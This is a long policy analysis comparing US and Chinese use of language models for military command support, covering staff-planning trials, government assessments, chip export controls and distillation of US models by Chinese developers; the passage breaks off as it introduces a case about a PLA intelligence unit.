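# Whether China leads or lags the United States in using language models to support military command

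## What language models do for a commander, and what a lead would mean

Military commanders make decisions with the help of a staff of officers who gather intelligence, work out what a mission requires, draft and compare plans, and write the orders. The US and Chinese armed forces are both bringing large language models into this work. These are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the jobs governments have in mind for them: combining intelligence as it arrives, recommending plans, and advising commanders up to the level of grand strategy.

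All of this is command support, meaning staff work that informs a decision the commander still makes. Autonomous weapons, which get more public attention, raise a separate dispute over whether software should ever pick a target or fire.

### Two armed forces and their staffs

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision. Armies divide the work among sections, and each section keeps a running estimate, which is a constantly revised judgement about its part of the problem, such as fuel, roads or enemy strength.

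The US chain of command for operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the heads of the combatant commands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A combatant command is a headquarters under a four-star general or admiral that runs all US forces in a region or for a function. The Army, Navy and Air Force train and equip those forces and provide them to the combatant commands. The National Defense University's *Why We Fight Jointly* (2026) describes the nine numbered sections of a combatant command's staff, including J-2 for intelligence, J-3 for operations, J-4 for logistics, J-5 for strategic plans and J-9 for work with other government agencies. The command that matters most for China is US Pacific Command. The Pentagon called it Indo-Pacific Command, or INDOPACOM, from 2018 until June 2026, as Simkins (2026) reports in *Fair winds,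 INDOPACOM*, so documents from that period use that name.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Four services and four specialised arms sit directly under the commission, and one of those arms, the Information Support Force, runs the networks that carry orders and intelligence, according to the EurAsian Times. The PLA's regional theater commands are the closest equivalent to the US combatant commands. In September 2024 the US commander in the Pacific held a video call with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, according to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

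The Pentagon's report on China's military describes an army that measures itself against the United States, its "strong enemy", and wants to be "world-class" by 2049. AI is a large part of that plan. The PLA expects "intelligentized" warfare, in which weapons, command and logistics all use AI. Beijing expects this shift to bring the next revolution in military affairs, according to a passage of the report quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) found that PLA specialists want large models to plan missions, fuse satellite, cyber and communications intelligence, and help commanders decide in confusing conditions. PLA researchers expect AI-enabled command to be the next development, but they seem to think it is a long way off, according to the National Bureau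 of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*.

### Language models, agents and their errors

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. This makes it good at summarising, translating and drafting, but it also means that false sentences read as smoothly as true ones. A model may name a bridge that does not exist or give a missile a range that appears in no document, errors that engineers call hallucinations. Two other faults matter as much to a staff. A model can miss context that every officer takes for granted, and it can present a guess in the same assured tone as a well-supported finding.

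General-purpose models also have rather little military knowledge. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers working with Llama, a freely downloadable model from the US company Meta, found its training text too general and too thin in Chinese. Developers usually address such gaps by training the model further on specialised text or by supplying relevant documents with the question. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes an example of the first approach, MilChat, which was built from Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open Chinese model, and answers questions about enemy equipment without a network connection. Officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College took the second approach in a wargame trial described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). Their model could process a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000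 words of manuals, orders and scenario data.

An agent is a language model set up to do a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and simulations. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another trial at the same college, in which two students built a chain of four agents. One agent read the order and the manuals and listed tasks, limits and risks, while another did the intelligence work. A coordinating agent merged their output into a mission statement and a timeline, and the last agent turned everything into a briefing without access to the original documents. The chain resembles a human staff and has a similar weakness, because the briefing agent cannot restore what the others left out.

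### One plan, from intelligence to order

Suppose a US Army division receives an order to cross a river within a few days and take a town on the far bank. (The Army's planning method is public, which makes it the convenient one to follow.)

The work begins with intelligence and data on enemy positions, ammunition stocks, the state of each unit and the loads that bridges can bear. In March 2025 Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* described such data as scattered across ageing, incompatible computer systems, so that officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it. A model can extract whatever concerns the river from the reports. The most obvious danger is that it invents a fact, but it may also count the same unit twice. If two units report the same tank company, the summary may list two companies, and every later step of the plan will then be based on an enemy company that doesn't exist.

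The next step is mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the order requires, including implied tasks, and what limits and risks come with it. The college compared 14 students doing this step by hand with the two using agents. The larger group took about five hours (its listed parts add up to five and a half), and the pair took two, one of which they spent setting up the agents. The experimenters preferred the agents' mission statement to the human one. But the agents drew no maps, which are nearly essential for a river crossing, and their briefing lacked risk assessments, which the experimenters attributed to gaps in the agents' instructions. They scored the whole briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human version.

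Mission analysis is also where officers seem keenest to use a model. A team writing in War on the Rocks found that students at the Marine Corps's staff college used one more often at this stage than later in planning, and more often on subjects outside their expertise. The students knew that models hallucinate. Asking about unfamiliar subjects is sensible, but an infantry officer who has to ask about bridging equipment would have trouble spotting a wrong answer.

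The staff then drafts courses of action, each a complete plan for doing the job, such as crossing at the northern ford by night, or feinting there and bridging the river in the south. COA-GPT, an experimental system, takes mission details as text or images and returns options within seconds. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, with 97 percent viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. Richards and Arrington, who report these figures, add that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand. Someone in a working headquarters would have to do that first, and the one-minute figure doesn't include that time. "Viable" also meant roughly that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, not that it would beat an enemy. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military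 Decision Making Process*, warns against this kind of trust in numbers and recalls Robert McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam.

Staffs should then test each option against a simulated enemy, turn by turn, through action, reaction and counteraction. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) reports that in division exercises plans tend to go straight from drafting to targeting without this test, partly because staffs try to fit two different steps into one meeting. A complete planning cycle takes a properly manned planning cell about two days. A model that reduced the work of testing enough for staffs to do it might therefore help more than one that drafts options faster.

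In the college's wargame, the model acted as referee. Its rulings kept favouring the officers' own side when they described every friendly action in detail, and they found the rulings far more realistic when they gave it only the main effort and the key tasks. One result still looked too favourable. Three friendly companies pinned down more than five enemy ones and kept 75 percent of their strength, while the enemy fell to 40 percent. When the officers asked for the reasoning, the model's answer cited air and artillery support at full effect, which they had unconsciously discounted. They reran the turn with weaker support, and friendly strength dropped to between 55 and 70 percent. This is better evidence that the officers had a hidden assumption than that the model's logic was sound, because the reruns could not show how effective the artillery and aircraft would really have been. The article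 in Small Wars Journal nevertheless treats it as proof of the model's logic.

Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes the order, which sets out who crosses when, between which boundaries, and with whose artillery. Fast drafting helps a lot here because the staff will revise the plan, which the Army calls an "interim product", as the fight goes on. Errors also do the most harm at this stage. A crossing time left over from an old draft can put a battalion on the riverbank without its covering fire. The U.S. Army paper recommends that planners hand the plan over face to face, so that a fresh team can ask questions and spot what the first one missed. A staff may skip that conversation if the machine's draft reads well. The mission-analysis article in Small Wars Journal discusses this risk as automation bias, the habit of accepting polished output as correct, but says training and human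 checks should contain it.

### Five meanings of "ahead"

A claim that one country leads in this field can rest on any of five things, and they need not go together.

The most familiar kind of lead is in the quality of the models. The Pentagon told Congress that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the performance gap with the leading US models during 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). This progress by developers does not show whether PLA staffs have the resulting models. A lead in computing power is separate. Models need chips and data centres both for training and for use, and a headquarters needs far more of them to simulate a thousand river crossings overnight than to produce a summary.

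Fielding means giving a system to working units to use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, reached 1.5 million users in 2026, as Nichols notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). That is impressive reach, but the total does not separate planners testing campaigns from clerks editing emails.

Evidence that a model improves staff work is harder to obtain. Staff must do the same task with and without the model, and judges must score the quality of the work as well as the hours spent, preferably without knowing which product is which. The last measure is the organisation's ability to use the advice, which depends on orderly data, officers who check what they get, and a commander willing to change a plan when the staff finds a flaw in it. PLA command culture is especially relevant to this measure.

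An invented case shows how the five can pull apart. Countries A and B each have 30 headquarters.

| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's score on a planning exam | 80 | 72 | A |
| Chips available to the military | 100,000 | 40,000 | A |
| Headquarters that use a model daily | 6 | 18 | B |
| Planning time saved where in use, at equal quality | 10% | 25% | B |
| Exercises in which commanders fixed a flaw the staff had found | 20% | 50% | B |

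A is ahead on chips and exam scores, but B saves more planning time. Averaged over all 30 headquarters, B saves 15 percent and A saves 2 percent, because A has equipped only a fifth of its headquarters and saves 10 percent at each. Installing the model everywhere would raise A's saving only to 10 percent, because its main problem is how its staffs use the model. A's commander would still have better support in a crisis that involved one of the six headquarters A has equipped and one of the 12 that B has not. Over ten years, A's advantage in chips might matter more than all of these differences. Counting the rows, which gives B a lead of three to two, does not show which side is ahead in any of these cases.

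### What outsiders can see

Neither government publishes the figures needed to fill in such a table. The US document that assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands is classified, and the Congressional Research Service could not identify a public way for Congress to track spending on those commands directly. The Pentagon did not include a budget when it announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI in planning major operations.

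China's use of these models is even harder to assess. The National Bureau of Asian Research judges that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because they lack systematic and reliable access to information. Research papers fill part of the gap, but it is easy to read too much into them. ChatBIT, a Llama-based model for military intelligence work, is known abroad because researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote about it. Cheung reports that they compared it with Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, and argued that ChatBIT was ready for deployment. Such a paper shows that the researchers built the model and thought well of it, but not that any headquarters uses it.

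The gaps in the evidence also differ between the two countries, which makes comparisons unreliable. US officers publish their failures, including missing risk assessments and skipped wargames, so American staffs can look worse on paper than Chinese staffs whose exercises are not public. A lack of reports about Chinese systems in daily use may mean that the PLA hides them well or that it has few. The public record also lags behind the technology. The Pentagon's assessment of December 2025 describes Chinese models as they stood in 2024. Both staff college trials used models of the GPT-4.1 class, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so their findings about what agents cannot do, such as draw a map, already describe old software.

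## What governments and analysts have concluded

Since December 2025, the Pentagon, a congressional commission and the chairmen of two House committees have each published an assessment of Chinese AI. The Pentagon says China is catching up, the commission says it is well behind, and the chairmen warn that the United States can no longer rely on a six-month lead. These positions conflict less than they seem to because each body examined something different, and none focused on headquarters staffs.

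### The Pentagon's report to Congress

The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's military seems to be the December 2025 edition. In it, the Pentagon says Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American language models in 2024, but it gives no figure for the gap and names no test. The Pentagon is comparing the quality of the models, and it still places the American ones ahead.

The department is more cautious about the PLA. It says language models are useful for answering military decision-makers' questions, among other things, and reports that China invested in decision-making aids throughout 2024. Its passages on language models do not name a headquarters that uses one. The material closest to staff work concerns wargaming. The PLA wants its staffs to run wargames that show the results of different courses of action, so that commanders can adjust their plans. The department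 judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to these wargames, a phrase US intelligence analysts use for probabilities of about 95 percent or more. That judgment covers only whether the work is under way, and the department does not estimate how far it has progressed.

The department found that the AI features Chinese firms advertised at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024 were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow jobs. Most of these products were drones and aircraft, so the finding has little direct bearing on planning software, but it is a reason to be cautious about taking Chinese sales material literally. The department also said that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare in 2024.

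The department asks Congress for money every year, which gives it a reason to make China look strong, but in December 2025 it also had a reason to play down China's strength. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the new edition dropped the alarmed language of recent years and highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations with Beijing. The preface calls those relations stronger than they have been in many years. The remarks about Zhuhai don't help a budget request, which would normally make them more believable, but they fit the softer tone. The sentence about language models is harder to explain by either motive, and outside analysts agree with it.

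### The Commission and the intelligence agencies

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The USCC published its latest assessment, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November. The commissioners judge that China trails the United States in computing power. They call the gap "substantial" and attribute it largely to US export controls on advanced chips, according to Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). They also found that China is trying to evade those controls to get chips for "intelligentization", its drive to build AI into its military, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

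Part of the commission's job is to recommend laws, and both findings support controls, since Congress would have reason to keep them if they are holding China back and to tighten them if China is getting around them. A finding that controls made no difference would have counted against the policy. The Pentagon also placed China behind the West in the most advanced graphics chips through 2024, which is evidence that the gap is real. The explanation for the gap needs more scrutiny than the claim that it exists.

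*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC's own research group, points to a different kind of lead. It argues that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let China put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots on a large scale. As data from this use accumulates, it might give China advantages that American companies cannot easily copy, even if their models keep scoring higher on tests. This argument about industry transfers poorly to command, because factory data may improve a warehouse robot or a supply forecast but contains nothing about how an enemy brigade reacts to a feint.

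The US intelligence agencies also imply that the United States is ahead. Their March 2026 threat assessment had a section on technology for the first time, and it stressed the need to *maintain* the American lead in AI, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. In an earlier assessment, which Dawn covered, the agencies thought the PLA would probably use language models to write fake news, imitate people online and support network attacks. Dawn did not list staff work among these uses.

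This emphasis on propaganda and hacking may arise because fake accounts and break-ins reach foreign networks, where American companies and agencies can study them. A theater command that uses a model to compare landing sites leaves no such traces. Official knowledge of Chinese military AI is therefore likely to be best on propaganda and hacking, the subjects least relevant to command support.

### The six-month claim

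On 20 November 2026, Republican chairmen John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Committee on Homeland Security released a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity".

The Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an inquiry into how Chinese models get into American companies' consumer products, rather than into military command. Over seven months the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of a popular coding tool. They also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so they may know more about the PLA than they have published.

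The foreword supports the six-month claim mainly with one comparison. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete exploits (programs that break into a computer system through a flaw) without human help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, a model the US company Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier because of the danger.

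Taken at face value, that comparison puts China five months behind, one month less than the lag the chairmen refuse to assume. But the count starts when the American model, Mythos Preview, became public. Developers test their models before announcing them, so counting from the day it first worked would give a longer lag. The company that made the comparison also probably stands to gain from restrictions on Chinese models.

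The other evidence is less relevant to the size of the lead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. But the strongest American models are not open-weight, so this rating doesn't show how far Zhipu is from the American frontier. The chairmen also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. This shows that freely available models can be used to do real damage, but a model well behind the frontier can be enough to break into a badly defended bank.

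A model's skill at hacking may reveal little about its skill at military planning. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts. Nobody can check a plan for a river crossing this way. A simulation can score the plan, but the score depends on what the programmers assumed about the enemy. Computer code is also plentiful on the public internet, while real operation orders and unit data are mostly secret.

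The Zhipu comparison is still decent evidence that Chinese models are good enough for long chains of staff work. Building a complete exploit takes many steps in the right order, with tools, and an agent that does mission analysis needs the same ability to keep going without losing track. Because the model is open-weight, the PLA can run it on a closed network without asking anyone abroad. The comparison does not show whether any Chinese staff does so, or with what results.

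The committees did find some evidence about the PLA. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story that ChinaTechNews.com reworked with AI, lists the main items. PLA units used DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, and people with links to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August. The military also explored using Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run agents, and considered using them for medical records. In the one item that directly concerns command, procurement records show that the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. These records are evidence of an intention to buy, and they are the most relevant evidence the committees have made public.

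The chairmen want wider federal restrictions on Chinese models and a competitive American open-weight alternative. They compare the situation to Huawei, the Chinese company whose network equipment Congress had to spend $5 billion removing. A vanishing American lead makes their case more urgent, but they also conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, which here means training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. If they are right, Chinese developers can follow closely but will struggle to overtake American developers by the same method.

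### Analysts outside government

Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, had given the same Select Committee a more conventional estimate in written testimony for a hearing in April 2026. Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier and described a clear US lead on tests of mathematics, coding and long agent tasks. The agent tasks are the closest of the three to planning work. Chan and the chairmen hardly disagree, because a five-month gap fits his estimate and the Zhipu model came out after the hearing.

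A lag in months is also a poor guide to the size of a difference in ability, because the difference depends on how fast the field is moving. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a developer who is five months behind has models that can manage tasks only about 42 percent as long as the leader's. If the doubling takes a year, the figure is 75 percent.

Chan measures companies' models, while the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US think tank, looked at the PLA itself. It found that Chinese military researchers consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect, and it is among the clearer proponents of the view that the PLA has a long way to go. But this finding compares the PLA with its own ambitions, and American staffs could be just as far from that goal. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on what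 the PLA is asking for and recommends continued monitoring to catch "early signs of operational deployment". That wording suggests the PLA is still acquiring its tools. CSET also warns that looser export controls would help the PLA, so its policy conclusion matches the commission's.

*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an essay on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, bluntly takes the opposite view, that China is or soon will be ahead in adoption. It argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", whereas the United States must first pass a bill. It also criticises Washington for failing to fund the AI strategy it announced in January 2026, in which the Pentagon declared that speed wins. The essay is arguing for more spending, and that case is stronger if China is faster.

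The claim plausibly describes what Beijing is legally able to do, but it fits actual practice in both countries less well. The Pentagon was already adopting commercial models before its January strategy. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* describes how it opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's models and announced that xAI's would follow. In China, state-owned firms dominate the defence industry, and the Department of War thinks they have little incentive to become more efficient. Corruption investigations had also reached at least 26 current and former managers at state arms suppliers. The PLA can instead go to private AI companies through conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks. The department says these give the PLA an "opportunity" to use commercial breakthroughs.

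Other analysts avoid a ranking. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industrial constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. Experts who spoke to Euronews for *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) thought the true extent of China's military AI was unclear, despite the country's public displays of drones and robot dogs.

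### How Chinese researchers and officers see it

Foreign readers mostly learn of Chinese statements about where the PLA stands through American reports, which tend to select complaints. The Pentagon's 2024 report, quoted by DefenseScoop, mentions Chinese military researchers who complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing material for foreign audiences. The Pentagon saw generative AI as a possible remedy. The complaint is about propaganda, but a staff short of people who understand the opponent will also find it harder to notice errors in a model's assessment of an American commander.

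The PLA issued one generation of operational doctrine in 1999 and did not begin the next until 2020. According to the Department of War, PLA leaders admit that they cannot make rolling updates as they learn. A planning model that follows the manuals will therefore be as out of date as they are. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised false reports to the commission's leadership, and a model that summarises such reports will repeat their false claims.

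Some statements are more favourable, such as the ChatBIT developers' claim that their model was ready for deployment. Researchers' incentives can explain both kinds of statement, since they have reason to describe a weakness when asking for funds and to praise the finished system when justifying those funds.

Chinese researchers' actions may be more informative. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported in July that they had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train their own. This suggests that they considered the American models better, at least for that purpose, since people rarely go to that trouble for a product they consider inferior.

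### What each assessment measured

The table sorts the main assessments by which of the five kinds of lead they concern.

| Source | Date | Where it places China | Main evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | December 2025 | Behind, but closer | Company and university models in 2024 | Model quality |
| Department of War | December 2025 | Modest or aspirational | Products at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow | Products on offer, a step before fielding |
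| Chan | April 2026 | Several months or more behind | Industry tests | Model quality |
| USCC | November 2026 | Substantially behind | Chips and chipmaking | Computing power |
| House Homeland Security Committee | November 2026 | Less than six months behind in some areas | One model's cyber exploits | Model quality, for one skill |
| The Cipher Brief | 2026 | Able to adopt faster | Contrast between Chinese state power and US budgets | Potential speed of fielding |
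| National Bureau of Asian Research | Undated | Far from AI-enabled command | Chinese military research | Fielding and ability to use advice |

The commission and the House chairmen can both be right, because a country can have far fewer advanced chips and still produce a model that is excellent at finding software flaws. The three judgements of model quality are also fairly consistent. In all three, China is behind, by a margin that shrank in 2024 and had fallen to about five months for one skill by September 2026. No one in the table measured whether a model improves a staff's work, which is closest to what a commander would care about.

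The remaining disagreement is about how quickly each military can put new models into use. Suppose a Chinese company matches a US model five months after its release. If US headquarters need twelve months to install a new model and the PLA needs four, Chinese staffs get that level of ability nine months after the US release, three months before American staffs. If the PLA needs eight months, Chinese staffs get it one month after American staffs. With a five-month lag in models, the PLA can lead at headquarters only if it installs them more than five months faster than US forces do. The Cipher Brief's argument implies that it can, while the Pentagon's remarks on Chinese industry give some reason to doubt it. The start date of GenAI.mil is public, but there is no comparable public date for a PLA headquarters.

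## Measures of chips, computing power and access to models

The American lead is widest in chips, and it is also easiest to check there because chip shipments across borders leave customs records and invoices. But chips affect command support only through the models a headquarters can get and run, and Chinese developers have found ways to build good models without matching American computing power.

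### The gap in chips

The USCC's 2026 report to Congress has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models. The commissioners found that AI chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon still trail those of the American companies Nvidia and AMD. According to Stan, China is also behind in high-end chipmaking, memory and chipmaking tools, and its software trails Nvidia's CUDA.

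China's weaknesses in chipmaking, memory and software reinforce one another. An AI chip performs many multiplications at once, and a factory that can print finer circuits fits more of them on each chip. US and allied export controls keep the machines that print the finest circuits out of China. Memory speed matters especially for staff work. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, so slow memory leaves the chip waiting even if its arithmetic is fast. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, so a team that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its code.

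*算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Chinese chips cannot meet the PLA's needs. AsiaOne, covering the same findings, reports only that the chips lag. Whether they fall short depends on the task. If a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one, the user needs three times as many chips and much more electricity. That is a serious burden for a company training a new model on tens of thousands of chips, but a minor one for a headquarters that needs a few servers.

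The United States has also eased some restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which it began imposing in October 2022. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial for certain sales with case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), capped a product's shipments to China at half the amount its maker shipped to customers in the United States. They also excluded prohibited military users and required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

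A House committee later found that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Some approvals were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Far fewer chips were probably delivered. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) in China in the third quarter. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them.

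### Chips for the PLA

According to 吳, procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show that PLA-linked units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. More recently, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, bought H200s and rented computing power. The PLA notices show only an intention to buy, and the earliest predate the 2022 US export controls. Command staffs also compete with nuclear simulation and cybersecurity programs for any chips that arrive.

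*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found firmer evidence of purchases. Working for C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, Kondi searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the companies selling them lacked the usual credentials. Kondi also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

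Those totals are tiny, and Kondi thinks they almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips mentioned in documents. Estimates for the whole country are far larger. Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips, although Nvidia maintains that the controls have effectively shut it out of China's data centres, as AsiaOne reported. Both claims can be true if resellers supplied the chips.

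*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they were shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

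The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because their price averages $350,000 to $450,000 in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show who uses the machines. SemiAnalysis also sells the more detailed data behind its estimate. Even if the true number were half a million chips and only one in 500 reached the PLA, the PLA would have a thousand.

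### Rented computing and the November rule

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by sending its data and code to a foreign data centre. Until November 2026, US rules on physical shipments left much of this business unrestricted. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

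The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. According to Kondi, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes it as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Later in November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) points to a possible gap in that order.

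The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also now need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers.

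The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

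Training a leading model takes far more than 760 chips, so the threshold affects companies such as Moonshot most. But Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

The PLA has little reason to rent foreign computing power for operational planning, because it would have to put its plans on machines in another country, where the operator could read them or switch the machines off in a crisis. Rented chips help PLA staffs indirectly, when a Chinese company uses them to train a model and then publishes it.

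### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The most specific figure is still the five-month lag of Zhipu's model at building cyber exploits, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited in November. In April, Chan estimated the lag in general ability at several months or more.

Chinese companies claim their models are closer to American ones. In July Alibaba published test results that placed a preview of its Qwen3.8 model second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Moonshot made similar claims for Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. A company chooses which results to publish and can prepare its model for well-known tests. Its rankings also leave out models that American companies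 have built but not released, which for a time included Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A lag of about five months, and perhaps longer on work that takes many steps, fits the evidence better than near-parity does.

If computing alone determined quality, a "substantial" gap in computing would probably produce a lag longer than five months. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the discrepancy. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that leading Chinese developers get subsidised computing and support from state investment funds, which let them keep operating despite heavy losses. Distillation is the most disputed explanation.

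### Distillation, step by step

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to produce training material for a "student", usually a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, and often the reasoning that led to them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that shows how little material this can take. In 2024 the researchers selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

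The training probably took very little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 9×10^18 operations. A very large training run might use 10^26, about ten million times as many. OpenAI had already done the expensive part, which was producing a model that could reason well enough to be worth copying.

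Other teams have done this more systematically. Alibaba's researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming work among several agents, and trained a smaller model to divide the work. This is close to what the coordinating agent does in mission analysis, although the researchers applied it to code.

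Military researchers use the method too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes the Reuters review that Baptista reported in July, which drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters added about two dozen case studies. The most instructive case comes from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing.

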